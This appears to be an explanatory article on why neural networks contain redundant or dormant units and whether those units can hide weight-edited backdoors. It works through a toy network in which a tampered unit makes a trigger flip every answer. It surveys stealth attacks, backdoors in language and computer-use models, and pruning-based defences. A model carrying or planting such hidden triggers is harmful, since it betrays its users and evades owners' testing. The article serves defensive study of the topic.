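Two copies with equal read weights can still diverge during training if their write weights differ. The balanced pair that Casper and colleagues constructed has write weights of 51 and −49. Because the slope for a read weight has the write weight w as a factor, the two copies' read weights would move in opposite directions at the next step, unless the network made no error. Weight decay also acts against such a pair because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 5,002 for this pair, but only 2 for two copies with write weights of 1, which have the same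 combined effect. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce pairs like this one, though someone editing the weights could.

Networks start from random weights, so two units are practically never identical at first. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) shows how the noise in training can draw them together. When two units are nearly the same, the difference between their updates is roughly proportional to the distance between their weights, so each step multiplies that distance by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.6 or 0.6, with equal probability. One step of each kind multiplies the distance by 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96, and after 100 steps of each kind less than 2% of it remains, even though the average factor is 1.1.

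Noise can thus keep two units' weights close together even where the average gradient pushes them apart. It can likewise keep a unit's read and write weights close to zero. Chen and colleagues prove for a simple one-unit network that the weights can collapse to zero when the noise is strong enough relative to what the unit could learn from the data. For larger networks, they prove a condition that is sufficient for collapse but does not cover every case.

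They then looked for the effect in VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a similar but smooth function, so dead ReLU units cannot explain the results. After training, several layers contained large clusters of units with nearly the same read weights, and units in the same cluster also had nearly the same write weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent units. In VGG-16, the share of independent units fell steeply where the number of feature maps doubles from 256 to 512.

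According to the theory, smaller batches should have had a similar effect to higher learning rates, because the noise depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. But the measured effect of batch size was irregular, so the theory doesn't fully explain the results in these networks.

### Many units, few directions

Two ReLU units can duplicate each other without being identical. If one unit's read weights and bias are α times the other's, with α positive, its activation is also α times the other's on every input, so the two are linearly dependent. Researchers call the clustering of read weights around a few shared directions *condensation*.

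Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, explain why units become redundant in networks that start with very small weights. At first the network's output is close to zero for every input, so the error on each example is roughly the full target value, and no unit has yet changed it much. The weights of all units in a layer then change according to the same equation. If that equation has only a few stable directions and the layer has many units, several units must end up sharing a direction.

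In one experiment, a network with 100 hidden units learned a curve made of four ReLU functions. The starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.0001. The active units' weights lined up along a few directions, and the number of directions grew as the network fitted the curve more closely. Some units output zero on all the training inputs and never changed direction, as the gradient argument predicts.

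Condensation is rarely complete. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Xu, Zhang and Zhou found clear groups of similar feature maps in the last convolutional layer but much weaker grouping in the first. Networks with large starting weights may not condense at all, because they can fit the data while each weight moves only slightly.

Weight decay can still produce condensation in such networks, but much later. Xu, Lin and colleagues trained 200 ReLU units with large starting weights on just four data points. The network fitted the points within about 450 passes through the data, while its units still pointed in many directions. Weight decay kept shrinking the weights, so the error never reached zero, and the small remaining error turned the units towards the few directions that reduced it most. The units' sizes had settled by about pass 16,000, and their directions had merged into tight groups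 by pass 80,000. A network can therefore gain most of its duplicate units long after it appears to have finished learning.

### Copies as protection against dropout

Dropout directly encourages a network to learn multiple copies of a feature. If dropout switches off each unit independently with probability p, and one surviving copy of a feature is enough, then a feature held in k copies is lost with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.3 and three copies, this probability is 0.027.

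One surviving copy may not be enough if later layers use the sum of all the copies. Dropout with drop probability p usually multiplies the surviving activations by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average activation the same. For a feature of strength 1 shared equally among k copies, the variance of the sum is then p/((1 − p)k). Copying helps whether later layers need only one copy or the full sum, but each further copy helps less.

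| Copies | Chance of losing all of them | Variance of their total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.0081 | 0.11 |

The fourth copy lowers the chance of losing the feature by only about 0.02, and the unit it occupies could have computed something else. Copying should stop when that other use would reduce the training loss more than another copy would. This may partly explain why, in experiments by Morcos and colleagues, dropout protected networks against the removal of units only up to roughly the fraction dropped in training.

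Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, found that read weights tend to gather on isolated directions under dropout. Xu, Zhang and Zhou report that this happens even with starting weights of normal size, and that these networks reach a low loss sooner than networks whose weights gather because they started tiny. Identical units still drift apart a little during training, because when dropout switches off one of them, only the other has a nonzero gradient on that example. Later steps bring them back together.

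### What happens when networks get wider

Casper and colleagues measured how the number of spare units changes with the size of the network. They trained versions of several image classifiers with between a quarter and four times the usual number of units per layer. They also trained smaller networks on artificial data. Wider versions were at least as accurate as narrower ones.

To count prunable units, they ablated random sets of increasing size until 20% of the network's answers had changed. This limit is lenient, but the trends were similar at other limits up to 50%. In convolutional layers, they treated every position in a feature map as a separate prunable unit. To count redundant units, they treated each map as one unit and used the 5% tolerance described earlier.

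In a network with random, untrained weights, the numbers of redundant and prunable units should on average double when the width doubles. After training, they more than doubled in all but two of the main comparisons. The exceptions were redundant units in Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and prunable units in ResNet56 trained on random labels. Training therefore usually increases the share of spare units in wider networks.

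The number of needed units can still grow as a network gets wider. Suppose 30 of 100 units are spare, and doubling the width multiplies the spare units by 2.2. The wider network then has 66 spare units out of 200, and the number of other units has grown from 70 to 134. Casper and colleagues found growth of this kind, so the wider networks were more than narrow networks with idle units added.

Some of their networks learned images with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only do by memorising them. At the standard width and above, these networks got at least 99% of the training labels right, and the number of redundant units still more than doubled with each doubling of width. Redundant units therefore don't show that a network has found a simple rule that also works on new images.

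In AlexNets that differed only in the variance of their random starting weights, settings that produced more prunable units produced fewer redundant ones. Replacing the bell-shaped distribution of starting weights with a uniform one of similar variance made little difference. Dropout, weight decay and data augmentation had only modest effects on the growth in the number of either kind of unit.

Dead units may follow the same trend, but Dufort-Labbé and colleagues contradict themselves. They write in the main text that the share of live units typically rises with width, but in the caption of the corresponding chart they write that the share of dying units rises. The caption fits their explanation better, since they argue that wider networks start with smaller weights, closer to the point of inactivity.

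### Waste, easier training or insurance

Dropout had only a modest effect in Casper and colleagues' networks, so copying as protection against dropout cannot be the main source of redundancy there. Dead units, collapse and condensation can all occur without dropout. Weight decay doesn't necessarily remove the resulting copies, because merging them can leave the penalty unchanged. For example, a ReLU unit with a read weight and a write weight of 1 has a sum of squares of 2. Two copies, each with a read weight and a write weight of √½, together compute the same function, and their four squares also add up to 2.

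One interpretation is that spare units are waste from a network larger than it needs to be. Dead units fit this interpretation best. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues deleted dead units during training, almost as soon as they appeared, and the final accuracy was the same as when the units were left in. But only a limited number of units can die without reducing accuracy. When the researchers deliberately killed more units by adding noise and a stronger penalty, a ResNet-50 lost about 62% of its feature maps and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.0% to 71.5%.

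Spare units may also have made the network easier to train. Xu, Zhang and Zhou trained two-layer networks of different widths 50 times each. The networks tended to get stuck at similar levels of loss, but the wider ones spent more of their training at low levels. A narrow network can be stuck at a point where any small change to its weights raises the loss. Splitting one of its units into two copies, with write weights that add up to the original, leaves the outputs unchanged and all the slopes of the loss at zero. But in the wider network, training can also move the two copies in opposite directions, which may lower the loss. Copies that never separate are left over as spare units.

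This account would explain why engineers train large networks and then prune much of them, when they could have trained small ones. It would also explain why a finished network may not need a unit that it might have needed during training to reach the same loss. However, the evidence for the escape route comes from small networks, and even if a network escapes more easily, any particular spare unit may have played no part.

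The third possibility is that the copies improve the finished network. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept random subsets of the last hidden layer and zeroed the rest without retraining. About 100 of 512 units were enough to classify nearly all the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, and about 200 of 1,024 were enough for CIFAR-100. Doimo and colleagues call subsets of at least this size "clones", because each carries almost the same information as the full layer, with small errors that are independent of those in the others.

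Averaging over more clones reduces these errors, so the discarded units helped somewhat on new images. In these networks, which had no dropout, the excess test error (the amount above the lowest attainable error) fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of units. At that rate, cutting the layer from 512 units to 128 doubles the excess error, even though the network still gets almost every training image right.

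Clones formed only when the network was trained with weight decay and classified all its training images correctly. A ResNet50 with 8,192 units in its last hidden layer misclassified about 8% of the ImageNet training images and had no clones. This is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' finding that 90% of the units in a narrower ResNet50 layer were dispensable for CIFAR-10, because they trained a new output layer for that easier task.

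Better averages help the intact network, but training without dropout never rewards a network for surviving the loss of a unit, because it never removes one. In the earlier example, the backup Q = ReLU(x1 − P) outputs zero on every training example while P works, so it gets no gradient. Ordinary training can produce such a unit by accident but cannot improve it as a backup. Dropout can, because it sometimes switches off P while leaving Q on. The difficulty of training a silent backup without dropout supports the view of Ahmad and colleagues that compensation in language models comes mostly from components that were already active.

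On this evidence, most redundancy that arises without dropout is best explained as a by-product of how gradients work, though some of it is useful for averaging. "Insurance" describes the redundancy in networks trained with dropout much better than in those trained without it.

### Longer training and language models

Longer training can use up spare units or create more of them. In the small network that learned a curve made of four ReLU functions, the number of groups of similar units grew while there was still something to fit, so redundancy fell. Chen and colleagues observed the opposite in VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by step 10,000, but the number of independent units kept falling as training continued at a high learning rate. The networks that stayed longest at that rate also reached the highest test accuracy once the rate dropped. The late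 merging that Xu, Lin and colleagues found under weight decay also suggests that longer training can increase redundancy.

These results are consistent with each other if a network gains more distinct units while it still has large errors to correct, and merges them once noise and decay become the main influences on its weights. Developers usually train a language model on most of its text only once or a few times, and its loss stays well above zero. A language model might therefore spend most of its training in the first phase, and it would also not meet Doimo and colleagues' condition for clones. However, this extrapolates from image classifiers and toy networks, and a language model can predict some kinds of text almost perfectly while still learning others.

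The transformer experiments closest to this question used artificial tasks. Xu, Zhang and Zhou describe a transformer trained to apply two simple arithmetic operations in a row, using fourteen of the sixteen ordered pairs that four operations allow. With large starting weights, it only memorised. With smaller starting weights, its weights condensed more, and with the smallest it also solved the two held-out pairs. Xu, Lin and colleagues obtained a similar improvement on held-out pairs with strong weight decay, using a coefficient of 0.8 instead of the 0.01 used in the earlier experiments.

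In both cases, the condensed weights were in the attention heads, where they help determine which positions in the text exchange information, rather than in the read weights of feed-forward units. The results make it plausible that starting weights and decay also influence how much redundancy a large language model has, but they don't show how much there is or whether it shrinks with more training. Voita and colleagues' count of dead units in OPT doesn't settle this either, because a count on finished models can't show when the units became inactive.

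## The argument that spare units can hide a malicious function

Training rarely corrects the weights of a unit that is inactive on ordinary inputs, so those weights could take many other values without changing the network's answers to such inputs. Someone who can edit the weights might use this freedom to put in a backdoor. That person could be a contractor who trains the network for its owner, a member of the developer's own staff, or a stranger who uploads an altered copy of a public model. The argument that spare units can hide the backdoor has four premises:

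1. Removing certain units barely changes the outputs on ordinary inputs.
2. Replacing such a unit with one that is silent on ordinary inputs changes the outputs there by no more than removing it did.
3. The values that the unit reads are enough to tell the trigger from other inputs.
4. The owner's tests never include the trigger.

If all four are true, the altered network passes the owner's tests but behaves differently when the trigger appears. *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) defines success for such a "stealth attack" by comparing the altered network's outputs with the original's, both on the owner's secret list of test inputs and on the trigger. The attack succeeds if the output changes by at most ε on every input in the list and by at least Δ on the trigger.

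### A tampered version of unit D

The four-unit network satisfies all four premises. Unit D is dead on ordinary inputs, where x3 is always 0, and it keeps its write weight of 5. Suppose someone changes its read weights and bias so that

D = ReLU(3·x3 − 1).

When x3 is 0, D is ReLU(−1) = 0, exactly as before. When x3 is 1, D is 2 and adds 10 to y.

| x1 | x2 | y when x3 = 0 | Answer | y when x3 = 1 | Answer |
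|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 10 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | yes | 12 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | no | 8 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no | 10 | yes |

Every ordinary output is unchanged, and ablating D still has exactly zero effect on ordinary inputs. But setting x3 = 1 now turns every answer into "yes", whereas x3 had no effect in the original network. A tester who tried x3 = 0.3 would notice nothing, because 3 × 0.3 − 1 is negative.

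### Whether networks have units to give up

The earlier counts of dormant units leave little doubt that many networks have spare units. With tampering in mind, Tyukin and colleagues removed units one at a time from a 128-unit layer near the output of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Removing any one of 85 units changed none of the classifier's answers to 1,000 images, and removing any one of the other 43 changed fewer than 3% of them. The images came from the network's own training set, where a classifier's confidence tends to be unusually high, so the count of 85 might be lower on new images.

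Narrow layers also had spare units. Tyukin and colleagues trained 100 digit classifiers for each of five layer widths. Removing the units with the smallest write weights left all the answers unchanged in over 90% of cases when the layer had 400 units, and in over 60% when it had 10. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) used a looser standard in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, and found that setting a feature map to zero reduced accuracy by less than 5% for about 90% of the maps in a convolutional network.

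These are all single removals. A backdoor that needs several units requires a set that is removable together, which is a stronger condition.

### Why a silent replacement does no more harm than removal

Let f(x) be the network's output on input x, and f₋ⱼ(x) its output with unit j set to zero. Someone then replaces unit j with a new unit that has activation z′(x) and write weights w′. Call the output of the altered network f′(x). The altered network and the ablated one differ in only one respect, the term z′(x)w′ in the layer's sum. On any input where the new unit is silent, z′(x) is zero, so

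f′(x) = f₋ⱼ(x), and therefore |f′(x) − f(x)| = |f₋ⱼ(x) − f(x)|.

The new unit outputs zero on ordinary inputs, so substituting it for a spare unit does exactly as much harm on those inputs as removing the spare unit by setting its output to zero. This holds for any measure of harm that depends only on the network's outputs, including KL divergence and the number of changed answers.

If the new unit is not perfectly silent, the bound needs another term. Suppose that moving the layer's output by a distance r moves the network's final output by at most L × r. Then

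|f′(x) − f(x)| ≤ |f₋ⱼ(x) − f(x)| + L × |z′(x)| × ‖w′‖,

where ‖w′‖ is the length of the list of write weights. If removal moves the output by 0.02, the stray activation is 0.001, the write weights have length 50 and L is 2, the total is at most 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12. Most of that comes from the imperfect silence. A ReLU unit can avoid this term entirely, but a gated unit usually cannot. The inequality applies to distances, such as the difference between two scores. KL divergence is not a distance in this sense, so two divergences cannot be added in the same way.

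The bound covers the network's outputs, but tampering can still change how much the other units matter. If someone replaced unit B with a silent unit, the output on ordinary inputs would be y = 2A − C, which gives the same four answers. But C would no longer be dormant, because B's contribution is already gone and losing both B and C changes an answer. An owner with the original network's ablation scores could notice the difference without finding the trigger.

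### Whether one unit can recognise the trigger

D can respond to x3 because it receives x3 directly. A unit in a later layer can use only the information that earlier layers pass on. If D were in a second layer and received only A, B and C, no read weights would let it respond to x3, because those three units have the same values whether x3 is 0 or 1.

A threshold on a weighted sum of that information must also separate the trigger from other inputs, since a ReLU unit is active only when such a sum exceeds its threshold. For example, no single ReLU unit can be active when exactly one of two features is present and inactive when both or neither are.

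Separation is easier when a unit receives more values. According to Tyukin and colleagues, earlier theory could guarantee success with a probability no higher than 1 − M/2ⁿ, where M is the number of test inputs and n is the number of dimensions in which the activations vary. With 1,000 test inputs, that limit is about 2% for 10 dimensions and 99.9% for 20. Their own theorems bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1 for any fixed number of dimensions, but assume that the attacker can find, with great accuracy, an input that produces a chosen pattern of activations.

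Real networks may have fewer useful dimensions than units. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, a typical image activated only about 9 of the 128 units in the layer, too few for the earlier formula to guarantee anything. The new unit was still silent on all 1,000 test images in 13 of 20 attempts. In the other seven, the attack failed because the unit responded to some of the images.

These experiments used a single, specially computed image as the trigger. A sticker that has to work on any photograph is harder to use as a trigger, because the unit must detect it against any background. Two studies show that such general triggers are possible. Hong and colleagues put backdoors into image classifiers by editing existing weights, without retraining the networks or adding units. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) showed that altering a few dormant units can make a language model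 that operates a computer issue an attacker's command when a trigger appears. These results show that the premises can all be true of a real network, but not how often they are.

### The chance of meeting the trigger

Random tests can miss a rare trigger just as they can miss a rarely active unit. If one input per million contains the trigger, the chance of meeting it at least once in 100,000 independently drawn tests is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million tests. Even if the trigger appears in a test, the tester may not notice, because the wrong answer it causes would look like any of the roughly 1,000 mistakes that a 99% accurate classifier makes in 100,000 tests.

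An attacker can also choose a trigger that ordinary data never contains. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put theirs in the bottom right corner of images of handwritten digits, after checking that this corner was always dark, so no ordinary test image would have contained it. For text, the number of possible triggers is enormous. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model whose developers planted a harmless nine-token trigger for research. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁵ sequences of that length.

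An attacker also has a reason to avoid triggers that are only moderately rare. In a product that receives ten million inputs a day, a one-in-a-million trigger would turn up by accident about ten times a day, and users might report the results.

The premise is therefore very plausible if testers draw ordinary inputs at random, but much less so if they search for the trigger, for instance by looking for inputs that activate particular units.

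### Where the "spare capacity" explanation came from

*BadNets* first describes a simple backdoor in which one network does the user's task, a second detects the trigger, and a final layer lets the second override the first. But a user who has specified the network's size would notice the extra network. To test whether a single network of the specified size could do both jobs, Gu and colleagues trained digit classifiers on data that included mislabelled images with the trigger. In attacks meant to make the classifier mistake one digit for another, the error rate on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not get the intended wrong label.

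Some feature maps in the first layer of these classifiers appeared to respond only to the trigger. In a larger network for US traffic signs, Gu and colleagues found no such maps in the first layer, but three groups of units in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, observed similar units in face and speech recognition networks. They concluded that any network with a working backdoor must have had "spare learning capacity", and credited *BadNets* with the observation behind this conclusion.

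"Spare capacity" can mean that a network has idle units or that it can learn something extra. A successful backdoor shows that the network could learn something extra, because it learned both its task and the backdoor. It does not show that any units were idle, because the units that responded to the trigger were identified after training on the poisoned data, and a network trained on clean data might have used the same units for its normal task.

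The separation in the traffic-sign network was also imperfect. When Gu and colleagues amplified the trigger-related units up to a hundredfold before adapting the network to Swedish signs, accuracy on Swedish signs without a trigger fell from 74.9% to 59.4%, so the units were active on some ordinary Swedish images. A backdoor could also noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary US signs. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. An owner who knew how accurate a network without the backdoor was on each class would have had reason to investigate.

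### Backdoors that need no spare unit

Unit A is the most important of the network's four units, but it can carry a backdoor as easily as D can. If A became ReLU(x1 + 10·x3), nothing would change on ordinary inputs. When x3 is 1, A would be at least 10 and y at least 18, so every answer would be "yes". If A became ReLU(x1 − 10·x3) instead, the trigger would set A to 0 and turn the network's only "yes" into a "no".

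Liu and colleagues suggest that in real networks, a trigger could either drive normal units to unusually high activations or suppress them. They also trained backdoored networks in which ordinary and triggered inputs activated the same small set of units. In the last convolutional layer, this set was about 3% of the units for traffic signs and 15% for speech. The backdoor worked about as often as before in the face and speech networks, but its success rate with traffic signs fell from 99% to 90%. A backdoor learned from poisoned data therefore does not need units of its own.

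There is some evidence of sharing in language models too. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the Gaperon models, in which three Latin words switch the output from English to French or German. They compared the ten attention heads that carried most of the trigger's effect with the ten that mattered most when the text was already in the other language. Three to six heads were in both sets. Dividing that number by the number of heads in at least one set gives an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance.

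Ablating the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. It had no clear effect on French in the two larger models, which Lasnier and colleagues attribute to the large amount of French in the training data. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports, however, that in the model with 8 billion parameters, simple classifiers reading the running vector still identified the triggered text as English through the middle and late layers. The trigger's signal may therefore take a partly separate route before it affects the output.

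Both studies concern attention heads or running vectors, not single units, and the models can already switch language. A backdoor that makes a model do something it never otherwise does might depend more on components that serve only the backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors share components in the same way.

A backdoor still needs some kind of spare capacity. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define the "memorization capacity" of a learning problem. This is the largest number of separate groups of inputs, all absent from ordinary data, that a classifier of the given type can label in any combination while still labelling ordinary data correctly with probability 1. They prove that poisoning can create a backdoor if this capacity is at least one for groups of triggered inputs. If the capacity is zero, no poisoning attack can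 meet their conditions, which require an attack to work however much clean data the learner has.

One of their examples is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. If it has d inputs but the ordinary data vary in only s dimensions, its capacity for additive triggers is at least d − s. For the four-unit network's inputs, d = 3 and s = 2, because x3 never varies in ordinary data. A linear classifier on the same inputs would therefore have room for a backdoor, even though it has no hidden units and so no spare ones. Some linear classifiers have zero capacity when ordinary data can occur anywhere in a region without gaps.

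The theorems cover two-class problems and attackers who can only add training examples. They also require perfect agreement on ordinary data, but a real attacker may accept a small loss of accuracy. Within those limits, they correct the "spare capacity" explanation without refuting it. The room for a backdoor can come from inputs that ordinary data leave unused, such as x3 when unit A carries the backdoor.

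### What the weights and the network's shape give away

The four premises don't cover how the weights look. The tampering changed all three of D's read weights and its bias, so anyone with both files could immediately see the difference. Someone with only the altered file might still ask why one unit depends on an input that no other unit uses.

Tyukin and colleagues recommend comparing hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of a file, to detect changes made after a model leaves a trusted source. This does not help if the source made the change, because the only file to compare against is then the altered one.

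Reading the weights may also have limits in principle. *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (2020) describes training one network on both a public and a secret task, and offers a proof that detecting the secret task is computationally infeasible. But performing the secret task requires a key, while a backdoor works in the network as delivered, so the proof does not establish that backdoors are equally hard to detect.

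An attacker could add a new unit instead of replacing a dormant one. The bound then has no removal term, because all the original units stay in place. On ordinary inputs, adding a silent unit is therefore at least as safe for the attacker as replacing an existing one. In experiments on digit classifiers, Tyukin and colleagues succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts when they added a unit and in 17 of 20 when they replaced one.

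Adding a unit has the disadvantage of changing the network's shape. A layer of 200 units becomes a layer of 201, and a program that knows the expected size can detect this without examining any weights. Reusing a spare unit leaves every layer the same size, which is its main advantage for someone who edits weights by hand. This advantage matters less if the attacker also publishes the network's design, since users then have no expected size to check against.

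### Whether compression removes the opportunity

Tyukin and colleagues recommend pruning and narrower layers, because compressing a network before an attacker gets access could leave fewer spare units to reuse. Their measurements give this idea some support, since replacing a unit tended to cause more severe mistakes in narrow layers. But even layers of ten units usually had one that could be removed without changing any answers.

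*Attack of the Tails* (2020) provides more direct evidence from federated learning, in which many participants train one model together and some may be hostile. In one task, the researchers varied the size of the model's internal vectors from 25 to 200 elements. Inserting a backdoor was easy at 100 elements or more and became harder below that. But shrinking the model also lowered its accuracy on the main task.

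Removing every spare unit would not prevent this kind of tampering. An engineer could delete D and merge C into B, which gives y = 2A − 2B and leaves every ordinary output unchanged. On ordinary inputs, neither remaining unit is dormant or linearly dependent on the other. Yet if A became ReLU(x1 + 10·x3), x3 = 1 would again turn every answer into "yes". To prevent this, the network would have to ignore x3, which is easy here but much harder when a trigger consists of ordinary pixels or words.

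Compression after tampering could instead delete the backdoor. Defenders have tried pruning units that have no effect on ordinary inputs. This would remove the tampered D but keep the tampered A, and it could also delete a unit that serves a rare language.

Quantisation is a form of compression that stores each weight with fewer bits and leaves every unit in place, so there is little reason to expect it to remove a backdoor. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports that backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time after quantisation to 8 bits, and that all the defences in its benchmark failed on the quantised models.

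Attackers can even exploit compression. *RIBAC* (2022) studies attackers who start with a clean network and insert a backdoor while pruning it, so inspecting the original network would not reveal the backdoor. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) built full-sized models that appeared clean in tests but had effective backdoors once a user pruned or quantised them. They recommend running security tests on the compressed model that will be used.

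## Testing for tampering by removing or exciting units

Ablating unit D has no effect on ordinary inputs, whether or not D has been tampered with. Any planted unit that is silent on ordinary inputs scores zero on this test, as does every dead unit left by training. In a layer of 10,000 units with 70% dead, a share that some layers of the largest OPT model exceed, one planted unit would have the same score as about 7,000 harmless ones.

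Single ablations don't expose the tampered unit A either. Removing A does a lot of damage on ordinary inputs, but it did just as much before the tampering. Ablation would reveal both A and D if the test inputs included the trigger. For example, when x3 is 1, removing the tampered D restores all four correct answers. But a tester who already had the trigger would not need ablation to discover the backdoor.

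### Deleting the quietest units

A defender who cannot tell which quiet unit is planted can delete all of them. Liu and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind, Fine-Pruning, in 2018. The defender runs the network on clean data, records each unit's average activation, and deletes units one at a time, starting with the least active. When accuracy falls below a chosen limit, the defender stops deleting units and fine-tunes the network by training it a little longer on clean data.

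"Fine-Pruning" tested pruning on three backdoored networks, removing units only from the last convolutional layer of each. The first recognised 1,283 people and identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. The second recognised spoken digits, and a certain noise made it report the next digit up. The third sorted traffic signs into three types and misclassified signs that had a Post-it note on them.

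The backdoors failed abruptly, but only after 68% to 82% of the layer's units were removed. That would be 174 to 210 of the 256 feature maps in the speech network's last convolutional layer. Liu and colleagues describe three phases. In the first, the defender removes units that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which has no effect. In the second, the defender removes units that respond to the trigger, and the backdoor stops working. In the third, the defender starts to remove units that the normal task needs. The defender can measure only accuracy on clean data, and so can't tell when the second phase ends. The safe course is to continue until that accuracy drops.

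The table gives the backdoor's success rate after each treatment. "Pruning alone" stops once accuracy has fallen by more than 4%.

| Network | No defence | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

The traffic-sign figures are hard to reduce to zero because any wrong answer on a triggered sign counts as a success for the attacker. The combined treatment lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 points, and it raised accuracy in the traffic-sign network.

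Fine-tuning alone should do little to a dead unit, because its gradients are zero. The traffic-sign result fits this explanation, but the face result does not, since fine-tuning alone removed that backdoor completely. Fine-tuning also changes the active units in earlier layers, which may have stopped the sunglasses from exciting the units that had responded to them.

Pruning alone does not work against a backdoor that shares units with normal functions, so Liu and colleagues added fine-tuning. Clean data activate the shared units, so fine-tuning on them can change those units' weights. With both pruning and fine-tuning, these backdoors had success rates of 0% for faces and speech and 37% for traffic signs.

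Fine-Pruning did less well in later tests. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, and Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, each applied it to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, giving the defender 500 clean images. The next table shows how often four kinds of backdoor still worked afterwards.

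| Trigger | Wu and Wang | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed patch | 5% | 3% |
| A pattern blended into the whole image | 65% | 3% |
| A pattern added only to correctly labelled training images | 3% | 93% |
| A different pattern for each image | 21% | 21% |

The two studies agree on the first and last rows but contradict each other on the other two. The kinds of backdoor are nominally the same, so the difference must come from details such as the exact pattern, how the network was trained or how far the experimenters pruned. Both groups were also promoting a rival method, although Zheng and colleagues tuned Fine-Pruning for its best performance. These results show that the defence sometimes fails badly, but not which backdoors it will fail against.

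### Scoring sensitivity instead of silence

Many harmless units are as inactive on clean inputs as a planted one, so Wu and Wang looked for a property that harmless units are less likely to have. A planted unit has to control the output when it becomes active. If a small change to its weights activates it on a clean input, the network should start making mistakes, and these should tend to be the attacker's chosen answer.

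Let h be the values a unit receives, w its read weights and b its bias. Wu and Wang replace the sum inside the unit, w · h + b, with

(1 + δ)(w · h) + (1 + ξ)b,

where δ and ξ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε. They choose these numbers for all units at once so as to raise the loss on clean images as much as possible. With the same ε, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one, and most of the errors were the backdoor's target class, although no image contained the trigger.

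With ε = 0.4, this test would flag the harmless original D in the four-unit network and miss the tampered one. On the input (1, 1), the original D has a weighted sum of 2 and a bias of −3. The worst perturbation changes its total to 1.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = 1, so D activates, y rises from 0 to 5, and the network wrongly answers "yes". The tampered D reads only x3, which is 0, so the perturbation can raise its total to at most 1.4 × 0 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.6, and it stays inactive.

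Multiplying a weight has no effect when its input is zero. In a deep network, perturbing the earlier layers also changes the inputs to later units, so a planted unit in a later layer is more likely to activate. The method is therefore more likely to work in real networks than in this one, but the planted unit must still be close enough to its threshold.

To turn the test into a defence, Wu and Wang give each unit a mask between 0 and 1 that multiplies its read weights. They then adjust the masks to minimise

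0.2 × (loss on clean images) + 0.8 × (loss under the worst perturbation).

A unit that causes errors when perturbed ends up with a small mask, and the method deletes units whose mask is below 0.2. On six backdoors, this lowered the average attack success rate from about 98% to about 1% without any fine-tuning, while accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Without the perturbation term, no mask came close to zero, so training the masks on the clean loss alone did not single out the planted units for removal.

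A stronger search for sensitive units can make the method less effective. For the blended pattern with ε = 0.4, pruning after a one-step search removed 233 of the network's 4,810 units and left the backdoor with a success rate of 0.5%. Pruning after a ten-step search removed 296 units but left the success rate at 31%. Wu and Wang attribute this to the stronger search making so many units look sensitive that the method can no longer pick out the right ones. They also found some sensitive units in clean networks, so a sensitive unit does not prove tampering.

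Fine-tuning with a high learning rate is a simple alternative. In the same experiments, it reduced the average success rate to about 3%, close to the new method's result, but it also lowered accuracy by 7 points.

Zheng and colleagues dispense with data altogether. A trigger is often a small change to the input, yet it has to produce a large change inside the network. They therefore score each feature map by an upper limit on how far its value can move when the input moves by a given distance. This limit, an upper bound on the map's Lipschitz constant, is

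(size of the unit's read weights) × (largest stretch of layer 1) × (largest stretch of layer 2) × …,

with one factor for each earlier layer. The "stretch" of a layer is the most by which its weights can lengthen a list of inputs. All maps in a layer share the later factors, so comparing them only requires the size of their own read weights.

The method deletes a map if its score is more than u standard deviations above its layer's average. The value of u is 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection of small photographs. Suppose a layer has 99 units with read weights of size 1 and one unit, like the tampered D, with read weights of size 3. The average is 1.02 and the standard deviation is about 0.2, so the cut-off for u = 3 is about 1.6 and the method deletes only the tampered unit.

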